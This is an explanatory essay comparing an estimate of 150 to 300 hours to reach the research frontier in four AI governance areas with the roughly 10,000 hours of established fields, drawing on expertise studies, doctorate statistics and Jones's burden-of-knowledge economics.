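# How long it takes to reach the research frontier in AI safety compared with established fields, and why few people are there

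## The estimate and what it means by the frontier

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Some of the work is technical, such as alignment research on how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Other work, usually called AI governance, concerns laws, companies and large strategic choices. Much of the field focuses on existential risk, or x-risk, the risk of an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The field is younger and smaller than physics or economics, so a newcomer might hope to reach its research frontier sooner. Reaching the frontier can mean being able to follow current work or, later, being able to add to it.

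In November 2023, AI governance researcher Zach Stein-Perlman guessed that a newcomer could reach the research frontier in any of four areas in 150 to 300 hours, compared with something like 10,000 hours in a normal field. He called this wild and asked why more people weren't at the frontier already (*Zach Stein-Perlman's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, 2023).

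### The four areas

AI policy is research on what governments should do about advanced AI. A researcher might ask whether a government should require companies to get a licence before training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and what that amount should be.

AI corporate governance, also called lab governance, is research on how AI companies should make safety decisions and how others can hold them to those decisions. Its questions include which test results should require a company to withhold a finished model, and who should be able to enforce that if the company's chief executive objects.

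AI forecasting is the study of when AI systems will reach given capabilities and how fast progress will be after that. One much-debated question is "takeoff speed", or whether it will take months or decades for AI systems to go from doing the work of human AI researchers to far exceeding humans at nearly everything.

Macrostrategy, the most abstract of the four, asks which large-scale developments and choices matter most for humanity's long-term future. Stein-Perlman gave his own example in July 2024, when he asked whether people should put effort now into the welfare of AI systems, in case those systems can suffer. He argued that near-term AI suffering would matter far less than 10^20 happy human lives, while a future in which humanity survives and spreads through space could be worth more than 10^60, so nobody should trade away survival for AI welfare today. He flagged as questionable his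 claim that today's treatment of AI systems is very unlikely to become permanent. Isaac Dunn challenged that claim in a reply, arguing that a small group in control of obedient AI might lock in the shape of the future without ever considering the welfare of the AI systems in it.

The areas overlap. For example, nobody can say much about a licensing threshold without some view of how capable the models above it will be, which is a forecasting question.

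### The post of 6 November 2023

Stein-Perlman thought that about 20 hours of focused reading would give a person the basic context on AI risk and threat models, which are specific accounts of how AI might cause a disaster. He thought another 100 hours would be enough to read everything important in AI policy with a focus on existential risk, and that 100 hours would also be enough for each of the other three areas.

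He then decided that his 100-hour estimate was too low, because it suited someone in his own position relearning the material at top speed. A newcomer is much worse at skimming and at working out what to read first. So he raised the figure to 300 hours for each area, or 200 with a good reading list, or 150 with a great one. He wrote that normal fields need more like 10,000 hours of engagement before a person reaches the frontier, and much more to read everything important. He ended that comparison with "Right?", which suggests he was unsure of it.

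He later added a note explaining that someone who has "read everything important" has the context to appreciate nearly all papers and can follow nearly all conversations in the field, except those between sub-specialists, but still has more to learn. He wrote that such a person also has "the generators" of good overviews, such as the list *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*. He seems to have meant that they understand the considerations behind such a list well enough to see where its proposals come from, and perhaps to produce something like it.

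The estimate covers the four areas and nothing else. Stein-Perlman said he didn't know whether alignment was similar.

The table below converts the hours into working weeks of 40 hours each. For the comparison, it assumes 2,000 working hours a year, so 10,000 hours is about five years of full-time work.

| What the hours cover | Hours | Full-time weeks | How many times over they fit into 10,000 hours |
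|---|---|---|---|
| Basic context on AI risk | 20 | 0.5 | 500 |
| One area, no good reading list | 300 | 7.5 | 33 |
| One area, good reading list | 200 | 5 | 50 |
| One area, great reading list | 150 | 3.75 | 67 |
| Basic context and all four areas | 620 to 1,220 | 15.5 to 30.5 | 8 to 16 |

On these figures, a newcomer could cover all four areas in four to seven months, and probably somewhat less, because some of the reading appears in the table under more than one area. But few people can read difficult material with full attention for 40 hours a week. At 20 hours a week, 300 hours takes 15 weeks. Ariel Simnegar, who replied that he would welcome a reading list, could spare two or three hours a week, and at that pace one area would take two to three years.

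Stein-Perlman's estimate isn't based on measurement. He reported no log of his own hours, no group of newcomers whose progress he had followed and no test that they had passed. He tripled his first figure within a few lines of writing it, on reflection alone. He was also in a poor position to judge how hard the material is for a beginner, as he more or less admitted. When he considered writing reading lists himself, he expected to suffer from the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty experts have in remembering what they once found hard. The estimate may still be right, but the range from 150 to 300 reflects the quality of the reading list and isn't a margin of error. The uncertainty about the whole guess is surely wider.

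The two sides of the comparison don't quite match either. The short figure is for focused reading, while the long one is for "engagement", which in a normal field would include lectures, exercises, laboratory work, writing and discussion. The milestones also differ, since the 300 hours are for reading everything important, whereas the 10,000 are for reaching the frontier, when one is still far from having read everything important. If one accepts Stein-Perlman's claims, the gap between his four areas and normal fields is therefore larger than 33 to 67 times. But that assumes "frontier" refers to the same sort of ability in both cases, and it probably doesn't.

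### Following a field and adding to it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002), two sociologists of science at Cardiff University, distinguished three levels of expertise. They started from their own field, in which a sociologist enters a science as an outsider and tries to learn enough to study it. A sociologist with no expertise can't do the study. Interactional expertise is enough "to interact interestingly with participants" and carry out a sociological analysis. Contributory expertise is enough to contribute to the science itself.

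Neither kind of expertise depends on certificates. Collins and Evans's best-known example, taken from the sociologist Brian Wynne, is the sheep farmers of the Cumbrian fells in northern England, whose land was contaminated by fallout from Chernobyl. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, and government scientists needed that knowledge to limit the damage. The farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects more than the scientists did.

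Interactional expertise is easy to underrate. A reviewer in American Scientist described it as the ability to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk". Collins rejects that description if it implies bluffing. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) illustrates the skill with an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves. Barish was about to build detectors 4 kilometres long based on a 40-metre prototype. He argued that the prototype had already reduced noise to the level the large detectors required, and that the hundredfold increase in length would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", an arrangement the large detectors would need. It had not. Barish agreed that a new arrangement could introduce new noise, but he held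 that this would be an engineering problem, not a fundamental one.

Collins had never built a detector or done a calculation in the field, yet he could find the weak point in the director's case. He has since tested this ability. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins, 2018) describes how a gravitational-wave physicist set technical questions for him and for a specialist, and other physicists tried to tell from the answers which was which. Collins did better than the specialist, though the organisers had ruled out mathematical questions, which helped him a good deal. In a second trial, where physicists marked the answers, he scored nearly as well as the specialists and clearly better than physicists from other fields. He wrote of his dispute with Barish that "nothing turns on what I think", and he never claimed that his fluency gave him a say in the physics.

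Stein-Perlman's note describes a person who can appreciate nearly all the papers and follow nearly all the conversations, which is close to interactional expertise. Collins treats 10,000 hours of "learning and practice" as a standard definition of an expert, and traces the idea to a 1993 paper by the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues. People become able to do something by practising it, so most readers will take the figure as the time needed for contributory expertise. A good part of the 33-to-67 ratio could come from comparing interactional expertise in one field with contributory expertise, which takes longer to acquire, in another.

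Collins and Evans give rough times for outsiders who learn to follow a science by living among its practitioners. An ordinary fieldworker takes one or two years, while Collins took about ten years of fairly intense contact. If the ordinary fieldworker worked at it full-time, which is a generous assumption, one or two years would come to 2,000 to 4,000 hours, or 7 to 27 times Stein-Perlman's figures. This calculation is crude, and it relies on sociologists who came to physics without training in it. Still, a large gap remains when both sides of the comparison are about following the work, so the mixing of two abilities can't account for all of the difference he saw.

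It also counts against the short figure that Stein-Perlman's hours are hours of reading, because on Collins's account reading doesn't produce interactional expertise. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, places "primary source knowledge" below it, as the level reached by people who work through the professional journals without contact with the people who write them. They lack a sense of which papers specialists take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that linked his claimed detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like any other journal article, and only someone among the specialists would have known that they ignored it.

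It is unclear how far this carries over to AI governance. Much of the discussion in the four areas takes place on public forums, where a newcomer can read established researchers' detailed criticisms of a paper. Stein-Perlman's own post and its replies are an example. A patient reader should therefore be able to learn some of what insiders know. But a good deal is also shared privately. The reading lists Stein-Perlman planned to check included a private collection and the lists that research institutes give to new fellows or staff, and he meant to ask for advice in various Slack workspaces. He also wrote that he didn't know what most AI governance researchers were working on. If someone already working in the area didn't know, a beginner won't find out by spending 300 hours on the published literature.

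His exception for conversations between sub-specialists also matters more than it seems. Collins points out that fields of expertise sit inside one another. Some physicists study gravitational waves, some of those build the detectors, and some of those design the suspensions for the mirrors. In a mature science, the frontier, where people add something new, is mostly at the innermost level. Collins and Evans estimate that perhaps a dozen scientists are directly engaged in a typical controversy. A person who could follow everything in physics except the talk of sub-specialists would be well-read but a long way from research. In a field with few sub-specialties, the same exception leaves out much less. So it makes the frontier in the four areas seem closer than it is only to the extent that they have developed specialties of their own.

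One point in Stein-Perlman's favour is that the line between following a field and contributing to it is sharpest where contributing means building apparatus or doing calculations. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, concede that they still can't draw it for subjects without an obvious practical component, such as literary criticism. Macrostrategy looks rather similar, since its practice consists of reading, arguing and writing. When Dunn answered the argument about AI welfare with a scenario in which its weakest step fails, he was following the conversation and arguably adding to it at the same time. AI forecasting and policy research are less like literary criticism, because a forecaster may have to build a statistical model and a policy researcher may have to draft a rule that a regulator could apply. In those fields, a person could understand every paper and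 still lack the skill to write a new one.

Collins's method could replace the guess with a measurement. A newcomer would spend 300 hours with a reading list, then answer the same questions about AI policy as an established researcher, and other researchers would try to tell the answers apart. Collins and Evans also suggest checking whether someone who claims interactional expertise can tell credible publications from the rest without an explanation. Both would test the ability to follow a field. To show they had reached the frontier in the stricter sense, the newcomer would have to produce work that specialists accept as new and sound.

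## How long established fields take

Stein-Perlman gave no source for his figure of 10,000 hours. Psychologists who study expertise made the number famous through studies of chess players and violinists. It may still be about right for research, but checking it requires other evidence, mainly the records of people who have earned doctorates.

### Where the number comes from

In 1973 the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase observed that nobody had become a chess grandmaster without about ten years of intense preparation. They guessed, very roughly, that a master had spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours looking at chess positions. They also thought a master's knowledge of chess was about as large as an adult's vocabulary, which normally takes about a decade to acquire.

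Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, collected evidence of similar delays. Chess players who had learned the rules after the age of 11 took 11.7 years to reach international standard. Composers took about 20 years from starting to study music to writing their first outstanding piece. They knew of only a few exceptions to the ten-year minimum, all of them close to ten years. Bobby Fischer, for example, took nine years.

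The 10,000 hours come from their own study of violinists. Professors at a music academy in West Berlin helped them choose ten students who might become international soloists, ten who were good but less accomplished, and ten training to be music teachers. The researchers also interviewed ten middle-aged violinists from leading orchestras. Each violinist estimated how many hours they had practised alone in each year since taking up the instrument. By the age of 18, the best students had practised an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones 5,301 and the future teachers 3,420. By 20, the best group's average had reached about 10,000.

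The famous figure of 10,000 hours is an average for ten people, based on what they remembered about their childhoods. Charness (2021), a psychologist who had worked with Ericsson, thought that most of the more than 11,000 citations of Ericsson's paper were probably for its estimates of practice hours. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularized the figure in *Outliers* (2008), calling it the magic number of greatness.

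Ericsson disliked this version. He pointed out that about half of the best violinists hadn't reached 10,000 hours by the age of 20, and that at that age they were very promising students, not masters. He thought that winners of international piano competitions had usually practised for 20,000 to 25,000 hours. He also complained that Gladwell had counted the Beatles' performances in Hamburg, although the study was about deliberate practice, which is designed to improve performance and includes feedback. In a later handbook chapter, Ericsson warned that people who only do routine work proficiently may not get better at it. The 1993 paper gives the example of typesetters with about ten years' experience, who improved their performance by 58% to 97% in 20 weeks once their employer offered a bonus for it.

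His last objection, that the hours vary greatly from one skill to another, is the most relevant to AI governance. In one of Ericsson's own experiments, a student called Steve Faloon became the best in the world at memorising strings of digits after about 200 hours, but hardly anyone had ever trained at it. In 1993, Ericsson and colleagues had already limited the ten-year rule to "well-established domains with a large number of active individuals". They also noted that standards rise as a field develops. Two of the greatest violinists of Tchaikovsky's day refused to play his violin concerto because they thought it unplayable, and today every elite violinist is expected to know it.

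A person could therefore be among the world's best AI forecasters after a few hundred hours, because few others have put in more. The frontier would be close in that sense. But the person's forecasts could still be unreliable, and someone who wants advice about AI cares more about reliability than about the forecaster's rank.

### How much practice explains

Psychologists have also argued about how far practice accounts for the differences between people. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled the results of 88 studies. They found that deliberate practice explained the following shares of the variance in performance, a measure of how much people differ:

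| Domain | Share of variance explained by practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | less than 1% |

Macnamara later repeated the violin study with a colleague, this time using interviewers who didn't know which group each violinist belonged to. Each of the three groups had 13 violinists. By age 20, the best and the good violinists had both practised for roughly 11,000 hours, and the least accomplished for about 6,000. Practice explained 26% of the variance, compared with 48% in the original study.

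Ericsson and his colleague Kyle Harwell replied to the critics in a paper summarised by Progress Focused's *Confirmation of the importance of deliberate practice in the development of excellence* (2020). They objected that the pooled studies included many kinds of practice that didn't meet the 1993 definition. When they kept only the studies that came close to it, the share of variance rose to 29%, and correcting for unreliable measurement roughly doubled that to 61%. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as deliberate practice.

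None of these studies measured researchers, and neither side's percentages measure how many hours anyone needs. If everyone in a field needed 10,000 hours of practice and had done exactly that, practice would explain none of the differences in their performance. Still, the low figures for education and the professions give some reason to distrust any single number of hours for intellectual work, because people who put in the same time seem to reach very different levels.

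### An estimate from doctorates

A doctorate is the normal route into research, and it is at least meant to lead to contributory expertise. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, surveys everyone who receives a research doctorate from an American university. Its report *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* covers only degrees that require a dissertation or similar project and prepare students "to make original intellectual contributions in a field of study". The latest figures are for the 58,131 people who received one of these degrees between July 2023 and June 2024.

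The survey has no data on working hours, but a 2020 report from the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, does. *PhD Life* combines two surveys with 1,069 doctoral students in the UK. They worked an average of 47 hours a week, over 50% more than undergraduates and three hours less than academics.

The table multiplies the median time from entering a doctoral programme to finishing it by 2,162 hours a year, assuming that students work 47 hours a week for 46 weeks. The median times for most fields come from NCSES's *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients*, and the one for the humanities comes from NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. The last column adds about 3,700 hours for four undergraduate years of 30 weeks at 31 hours a week, which is the most that HEPI's comparison implies undergraduates work.

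| Field | Years in doctoral programme | Hours to doctorate | Hours including undergraduate study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 5.3 | 11,500 | 15,200 |
| Physical sciences | 5.7 | 12,300 | 16,000 |
| Computer and information sciences | 5.7 | 12,300 | 16,000 |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 5.8 | 12,500 | 16,300 |
| Social sciences | 6.0 | 13,000 | 16,700 |
| Humanities and arts | 6.8 | 14,700 | 18,400 |

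So 10,000 hours is a reasonable but slightly low estimate for a doctorate. It depends on the working week, and British hours may not apply to American programmes. At 40 hours a week, a doctorate in the physical sciences would take about 10,500 hours, and the true figure is probably higher. In Nature's 2022 survey of doctoral students, 70% of respondents said they spent more than 40 hours a week on their programme, though they may not be typical.

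Counting the undergraduate hours is harder to justify. Among people with doctorates in mathematics, 81% had a bachelor's degree in the same broad field, but in computer science only 38% did. Most computer scientists therefore spent much of college on other subjects, and even mathematics students at American colleges take many other courses, so the 3,700 hours are best treated as an upper limit. They should also be counted on both sides of the comparison or on neither, because Stein-Perlman's newcomer will usually have been to college too.

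Counting from entry to graduate school instead gives a median of 8.8 years in the social sciences. That would be 19,000 hours if the students had worked full-time throughout, but many hadn't. The 8.8 years include time out and master's degrees in other subjects. For this reason, Hoffer and Welch, who analysed earlier rounds of the survey, distinguished elapsed time from time registered as a student. Even registered students in some fields often have full-time jobs.

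Counting hours only up to the first publication makes a bigger difference. A person who publishes a sound new result has reached the frontier in the stricter sense, even before receiving the degree. The American survey doesn't cover when this happens, so the figures here are only illustrations. A student who first published after two years in the programme would have worked for about 4,300 hours, after three years 6,500, and after four years 8,600. Adding undergraduate study to the three-year case gives about 10,200 hours, which is almost exactly Stein-Perlman's number, though nothing suggests he calculated it that way. A first paper is weaker evidence than a dissertation, since a supervisor has often chosen the question and may have done some of the work.

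An even earlier stopping point would fit Stein-Perlman's definition better, because doctoral students can usually follow their field well before they finish. In American programmes, they typically spend the first year or two on courses and examinations. If they can follow their field by the end of that period, reaching that point takes 2,200 to 4,300 hours after college. That is still 7 to 29 times his 150 to 300 hours, compared with 38 to 98 times for a whole doctorate.

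Doctorates are an imperfect measure in other ways. The hours include teaching, administration and waiting for experiments to work. They also aren't hours of deliberate practice. Ericsson's best violinists practised alone for only about 24 hours a week, so a violinist's 10,000 hours aren't comparable to a physicist's 12,000. On the other hand, the medians leave out everyone who gave up. Dementia Researcher's *The nine-to-five PhD* mentions an analysis of more than 26,000 doctoral candidates at 14 British universities, in which one in five never got the degree.

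The length of a degree also depends a great deal on how universities organise and fund it. In science and engineering, the median time from entering graduate school to the doctorate was 6.4 years in 1974, 7.7 in 1994 and 6.8 in 2024. The fall since 1994 is unlikely to mean that the research frontier became easier to reach. Mathematics, biology and sociology all take between five and six years, which may be because universities award the same degree in them, since the subjects have little else in common.

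### Whether researchers need the training

The economist Benjamin Jones has the best evidence against the idea that much of the 12,000 hours is convention and that a bright person could start contributing much sooner. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones 2008) uses data on 547 Nobel Prize winners in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, and on 286 inventors from almanacs of technology. It records how old they were when they did the work that made them famous, which may have been decades before the prize.

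The average age at which people made discoveries rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or by about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth. Jones estimated that about 40% of the eight-year rise happened because the whole population got older, so there were more people of 45 to make discoveries. The rest came from people starting their careers later. The people in his data typically became active in research at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000. They didn't make up for the late start by achieving more in later life.

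An earlier version of the paper, *Age and Great Invention* (2005), compared the scientists with athletes. The ages at which baseball players won their league's most valuable player award and runners and jumpers broke world records hardly changed over the century. This fits the idea that the growth of knowledge delayed the scientists, since baseball players don't have to learn more than their predecessors did before they can play. The evidence is weak, though, because athletes' bodies stop them competing at the ages when many scientists do their best work.

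Later starts could have many causes. Jones tested the effect of training most directly by using the world wars, which interrupted people's training for reasons unrelated to their talent. He looked at future prizewinners who had finished their undergraduate degree but not their graduate degree when war broke out in 1914 or 1939. They received their doctorates about two years later than people at the same stage in other years. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discoveries two to three years later, but the First World War had little effect on the age of discovery.

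Jones concluded that scientists had to make up the training they lost during the wars. If great work came with a certain age or maturity, the interruption shouldn't have mattered much. The delay to their degrees is weak evidence, since anyone who wants a doctorate has to go back and finish it, however little they learn. The delay to their discoveries is better evidence, but he found it for only one of the two wars. One could also object that the Second World War disrupted laboratories as well as education. Jones's conclusion gets some support from his finding that people who were 20 to 25 during either war were less likely to make a major discovery between 25 and 30, when the war was over.

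Physics is the most interesting exception. The ages at which physicists earned their doctorates and made their great discoveries fell in the early twentieth century, as quantum mechanics was replacing classical mechanics, then rose again after a low in the late 1920s. Jones thought that young physicists could reach the frontier fairly easily then because older theory had failed and there wasn't yet much new theory to learn. He didn't find the same pattern in the other prize subjects. So the time it takes to reach the frontier can fall, even in a mature science, when much of the existing knowledge stops being useful.

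*The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, questions Jones's measures and how widely his findings apply, and raises other possible causes. Jones himself considered whether scientists now train for longer to build the reputation they need for grants. He thought this couldn't fully explain the trend, because ages also rose among economists, who rarely need large grants. Winning a Nobel Prize is also a much higher bar than reaching the frontier, and the average prizewinner was nearly 39 at the time of the work. The estimate of when careers begin is more useful here, and it is close to 30.7, the median age at which people now complete a doctorate in science or engineering at an American university.

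### Moving from another field

The figures above are for people who enter a field at the start of their careers. Many people who might take up AI governance are older and have already spent thousands of hours on law, economics or computer science. They can presumably use some of what they know, but it isn't obvious how much.

Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields* includes an interview with Dashun Wang, who published a study in *Nature* in 2025 with Jones and other colleagues. The study covered about 26 million scientific papers and 1.7 million US patents. For each paper, Wang and his colleagues compared the journals in its reference list with the journals the same researcher had cited over the previous three years. The score ran from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. They then checked whether the paper was among the 5% most cited in its field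 and year.

The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the worse their papers did. Of the papers closest to that work, 7.4% reached the top 5%, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The rates for patents were 8.0% and 3.8%. Wang's group calls this the "pivot penalty".

Researchers who change direction may differ from those who don't, perhaps because they move when their old work is going badly. The COVID-19 pandemic offers a partial check, because it gave successful and unsuccessful researchers alike a reason to move. The group analysed 83,000 papers on COVID-19 and 2.63 million other papers from 2020. The COVID-19 papers had more impact than average, but researchers who had moved further from their earlier work still had less impact. Similarly, public interest in AI could win a newcomer to AI policy many readers, but the newcomer's paper might still do worse than one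 on the same subject by someone who had worked on it for years.

This is discouraging for experienced people, but not hopeless. The study covers published papers, so even the researchers who moved the furthest had produced work that a journal accepted, and nothing suggests that most of them took a second doctorate first. Their chance of writing something highly influential was about 70% lower. Citations partly depend on whether a researcher is known in the new field, so some of this drop may reflect a lack of contacts and reputation more than a lack of knowledge.

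The study doesn't show how many hours it takes to recover. Wang told Physics World that changing direction is difficult and carries a penalty "at least initially", so the penalty may fade. He advised researchers to base their new work on the conventions of either their old field or the new one. He also wanted institutions to give people who move protected time or pair them with established scholars in the new field.

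On that advice, a lawyer who wants to work on AI would do better to start with a topic like the liability of AI companies than with takeoff speeds. She might well write a sound paper on liability after 300 hours of reading about AI, but only because she had already spent several years learning law. A fair comparison with physics would have to count those years too.

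## What economic theory predicts when the frontier is close

If people could reach the frontier of AI policy in a few hundred hours, while physics took more than ten thousand, one would expect some aspiring physicists to switch. They would keep switching until crowding made AI policy no better a choice than physics. Stein-Perlman's question about why so few people were at the frontier is therefore partly an economic one.

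The most relevant theory comes from Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*. Jones argues that people must learn what is already known before they can add to it, and that this gets harder as knowledge accumulates. The frontier is further away in some fields and periods than in others. People can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower part of their field, but then those who specialise need colleagues who know the rest. Jones uses the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin, an engineer, was probably the only person in the world who did.

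### Six facts about inventors

Jones used records of 2.9 million US patents from 1963 to 1999. Those from 1975 onwards include the inventors' names, so he could follow people from one patent to the next. The records don't include dates of birth, so he wrote a program that looked up inventors by name and postcode on a public-records website. It found a unique match for 56,281 of them.

Among inventors who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade between 1985 and 1999. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors per patent in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period. Inventors also became more specialised. Jones measured this by how often people who patented alone changed technological category between consecutive patents, and the probability of a change fell by about 6% a decade.

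He then compared fields of different depth. To estimate how much knowledge a patent built on, he counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents that built on more knowledge had larger teams, and solo inventors who started with such a patent were less likely to change category afterwards. But inventors in deep fields were hardly any older when they got their first patent. The average age was about 29 in 31 of 36 categories, and it differed little between nuclear technology and furniture. Average team size varied much more, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs.

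Jones found the last of these six facts surprising, since one would expect a newcomer to need longer to master drugs than toys. But it is weaker than it looks, because the average ages at first patent for the 36 categories include only people who got that patent between the ages of 23 and 33. Someone who trained for a deep field until 36 is left out, so the averages were bound to be fairly close. He tried other age ranges and found that a large increase in depth (one standard deviation) went with at most about 0.1 years of extra age, but those ranges were no wider.

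### How people choose what to learn

In the model that Jones built to explain these facts, each person chooses between ordinary work and innovation. An innovator also chooses a field and how broadly to learn it. He pictures the knowledge underlying a field as a circle. The depth of the field, D, is how much there is to learn, and a person's breadth, b, is the share of the circle they learn. The cost of their education is

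E = (b × D)^ε

where ε is a positive number that determines how steeply the cost rises. Learning half of a field with a depth of 10 costs the same as learning all of a field with a depth of 5.

The rate at which an innovator has new ideas is

A × X^χ × L^(−σ) × b^β

Here A is how promising the field is, and X is the general level of technology, which makes new ideas easier to find if χ is positive and harder if χ is negative. L is the number of people with the same speciality. σ is between 0 and 1, so each extra person makes the others somewhat less productive, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The last term, b^β, means that people who know more of their field have more ideas.

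People choose the career with the highest lifetime income, minus the cost of their education. If one field pays better than the others, more people enter it, and each of them has fewer new ideas to sell. Entry stops when every field pays the same as ordinary work.

Innovators also keep broadening their knowledge until a little more would cost as much as it earned. With these equations, that happens when

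E = U × β / (ε − β)

where U is lifetime income after the cost of education. The fraction is the same in every field, and so is U once people have stopped moving. So everyone in the same generation buys the same amount of education, whatever their field. In a deep field it covers a smaller share of the circle, and people there are more specialised and need larger teams. Over time, incomes rise and people buy more education, but if depth grows fast enough, they still end up knowing a smaller share of their field.

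This accounts for all six facts, but it is hard to judge how strongly that supports the model. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones 2005), an earlier working paper with the same title, presented the facts as predictions derived from the model and then tested. The later version starts with the facts and uses the model to explain them together. If Jones already knew the facts when he built the model, the fit is weaker evidence for it.

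If the model is right, though, it casts doubt on the figure of 10,000 hours. Doctorates in mathematics, biology and sociology might take similar times because people choose to invest about the same amount in each, rather than because the subjects are equally deep. The length of a doctorate would then be a poor guide to the minimum a person must learn to do something new.

### Other explanations for the trends

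The trends in the patent data could have other causes. Perhaps cautious funders favour established applicants and safe projects that need a lot of labour, while universities demand more qualifications as competition for jobs increases. Researchers would then get older and teams would get larger even if the amount to learn had not grown.

The patent data are a fairly good answer to this, because an inventor needs neither a grant nor a doctorate. Team size rose in all 36 categories, and both team size and age at first patent rose for every type of patent owner, including companies, governments and individuals. Jones could find ages only for inventors who had worked independently at least once, because a patent included the inventor's postcode only if they hadn't yet signed over the rights to a company or university. This makes them unrepresentative of inventors in general, but it also makes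 academic hiring an unlikely reason for their late start.

Jones also points out that people were studying for longer while specializing more narrowly. If the amount to learn had not grown, he argues, the extra education should have made them broader. The argument is good but not conclusive. Competition for credentials could add years of study without adding much knowledge, and as the number of researchers grows, each can make a living from a smaller niche. Together these would produce the same pattern.

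The baby boom might also explain part of the rise in age. American births peaked in 1957 and had fallen a long way by the early 1970s. As a result, the population aged 25 to 35 was a little older in 1999 than in 1985, and the average age of new inventors in that range would have risen somewhat even if training hadn't changed. Jones adjusted for technology, ownership and team size, but those adjustments wouldn't remove this effect.

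Another objection to the model is that people needn't learn everything their work depends on. A biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one, and this kind of specialisation makes research easier. The model requires a team's members to know, between them, everything underlying their field. One could defend it by counting as depth only what somebody on the team must understand, but then depth can fall when tools improve, even as the total stock of knowledge grows.

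New knowledge can also make old knowledge unnecessary. Jones accepts this point and suggests that a future scientific revolution could reduce the burden.

The quantum revolution, when physicists began to make their discoveries younger, seems to have brought the frontier closer. Jones and Weinberg (2011) recount in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* that Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examinations at 21 because he knew little about classical electromagnetism. Within four years he had developed matrix mechanics and the uncertainty principle. They also examined the 100 most-cited papers of each year and found that physicists' preference for citing recent work, compared with other scientists', peaked around 1935. Individual physicists changed their citation habits during their careers, so an influx of young people wasn't the only reason. However, theoretical work also became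 more common in physics at the time, and theorists tend to make their discoveries younger, so Jones and Weinberg don't claim to have identified what caused the shift toward younger discoveries.

These objections give little reason to doubt that people must learn something before they can contribute, or that they prefer to learn less if the rewards are the same. Applying the theory to AI governance requires little more than these two assumptions. The objections matter more for the claim that the burden must keep growing.

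### What should happen in an easy field

The model includes a formula for the relative size of two fields, j and k:

L_j / L_k = [(A_j / A_k) × (D_k / D_j)^β]^(1/σ)

A field attracts more people if it is more promising or less deep. Suppose AI policy and physics were equally promising, but physics were 33 times as deep (10,000 hours compared with 300). If β and σ were equal, AI policy should have 33 times as many researchers as physics. If β were a tenth of σ, it should have only 1.4 times as many. Jones doesn't give values for either, so the formula predicts which field should be larger but not by how much.

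The people who enter should also learn more broadly. In the model, AI policy researchers would spend as much on their education as physicists do, and they would use it to cover 33 times as large a share of their field. This is absurd if taken literally, because nobody needs to learn all of AI policy many times over, but they could go on to learn AI forecasting, corporate governance, law or statistics. On Stein-Perlman's figures, all four areas together take at most 1,220 hours, which leaves a lot of time for other subjects. So the model predicts generalists who move easily between areas and often work alone, rather than a crowd of people with 300 hours of reading each. One could check this by counting how many authors AI governance papers have and how often those authors change topic, though a shortage of money would also keep teams small.

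If a field seems easy and few people enter it for years, at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. The most obvious candidate is the assumption about rewards. In the model, an inventor who enters an empty field has all its ideas to herself and can sell them, so no field stays empty. But a policy researcher can't charge governments a royalty for a good licensing rule, so somebody has to decide to pay for the research. If nobody does, the field may stay nearly empty however easy and important it is.

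The model also assumes that employers never reject a qualified newcomer and that everyone knows about every field. The second assumption is unrealistic even for inventors. Research summarised in Jones's (2022) lecture slides, *Human Capital and Innovation*, found that children are much more likely to become inventors if they grow up in a place with many inventors, and more likely still if they spend more of their childhood there. They also tend to patent in exactly the same narrow category as their fathers. Very few people grow up near an AI policy researcher, so many who would be good at the work may never have thought of it.

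Another possibility is that people hadn't had time to move. Stein-Perlman wrote his post less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the model doesn't account for how long people take to change fields. Reading for 300 hours takes two months of full-time work, but it takes longer to hear about a field, decide to leave a job and find funding. This is a reasonable explanation for a shortage in 2023, but it would be a poor one if the shortage persisted.

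Finally, the estimate of how many hours people need before they can contribute may be too low. If they need several thousand, AI policy isn't an unusually easy field, and the small number of people in it is less surprising.

Different evidence would support each of these explanations. If there is too little money, there should be few paid positions. If employers are turning capable people away, those positions should have many good applicants. If people don't know about the field, employers should struggle to fill vacancies, and publicity should help. If the field is still catching up, it should be growing fast. If Stein-Perlman underestimated the hours, people who have done the reading should still be unable to produce work that specialists accept.

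### How much the hours should matter

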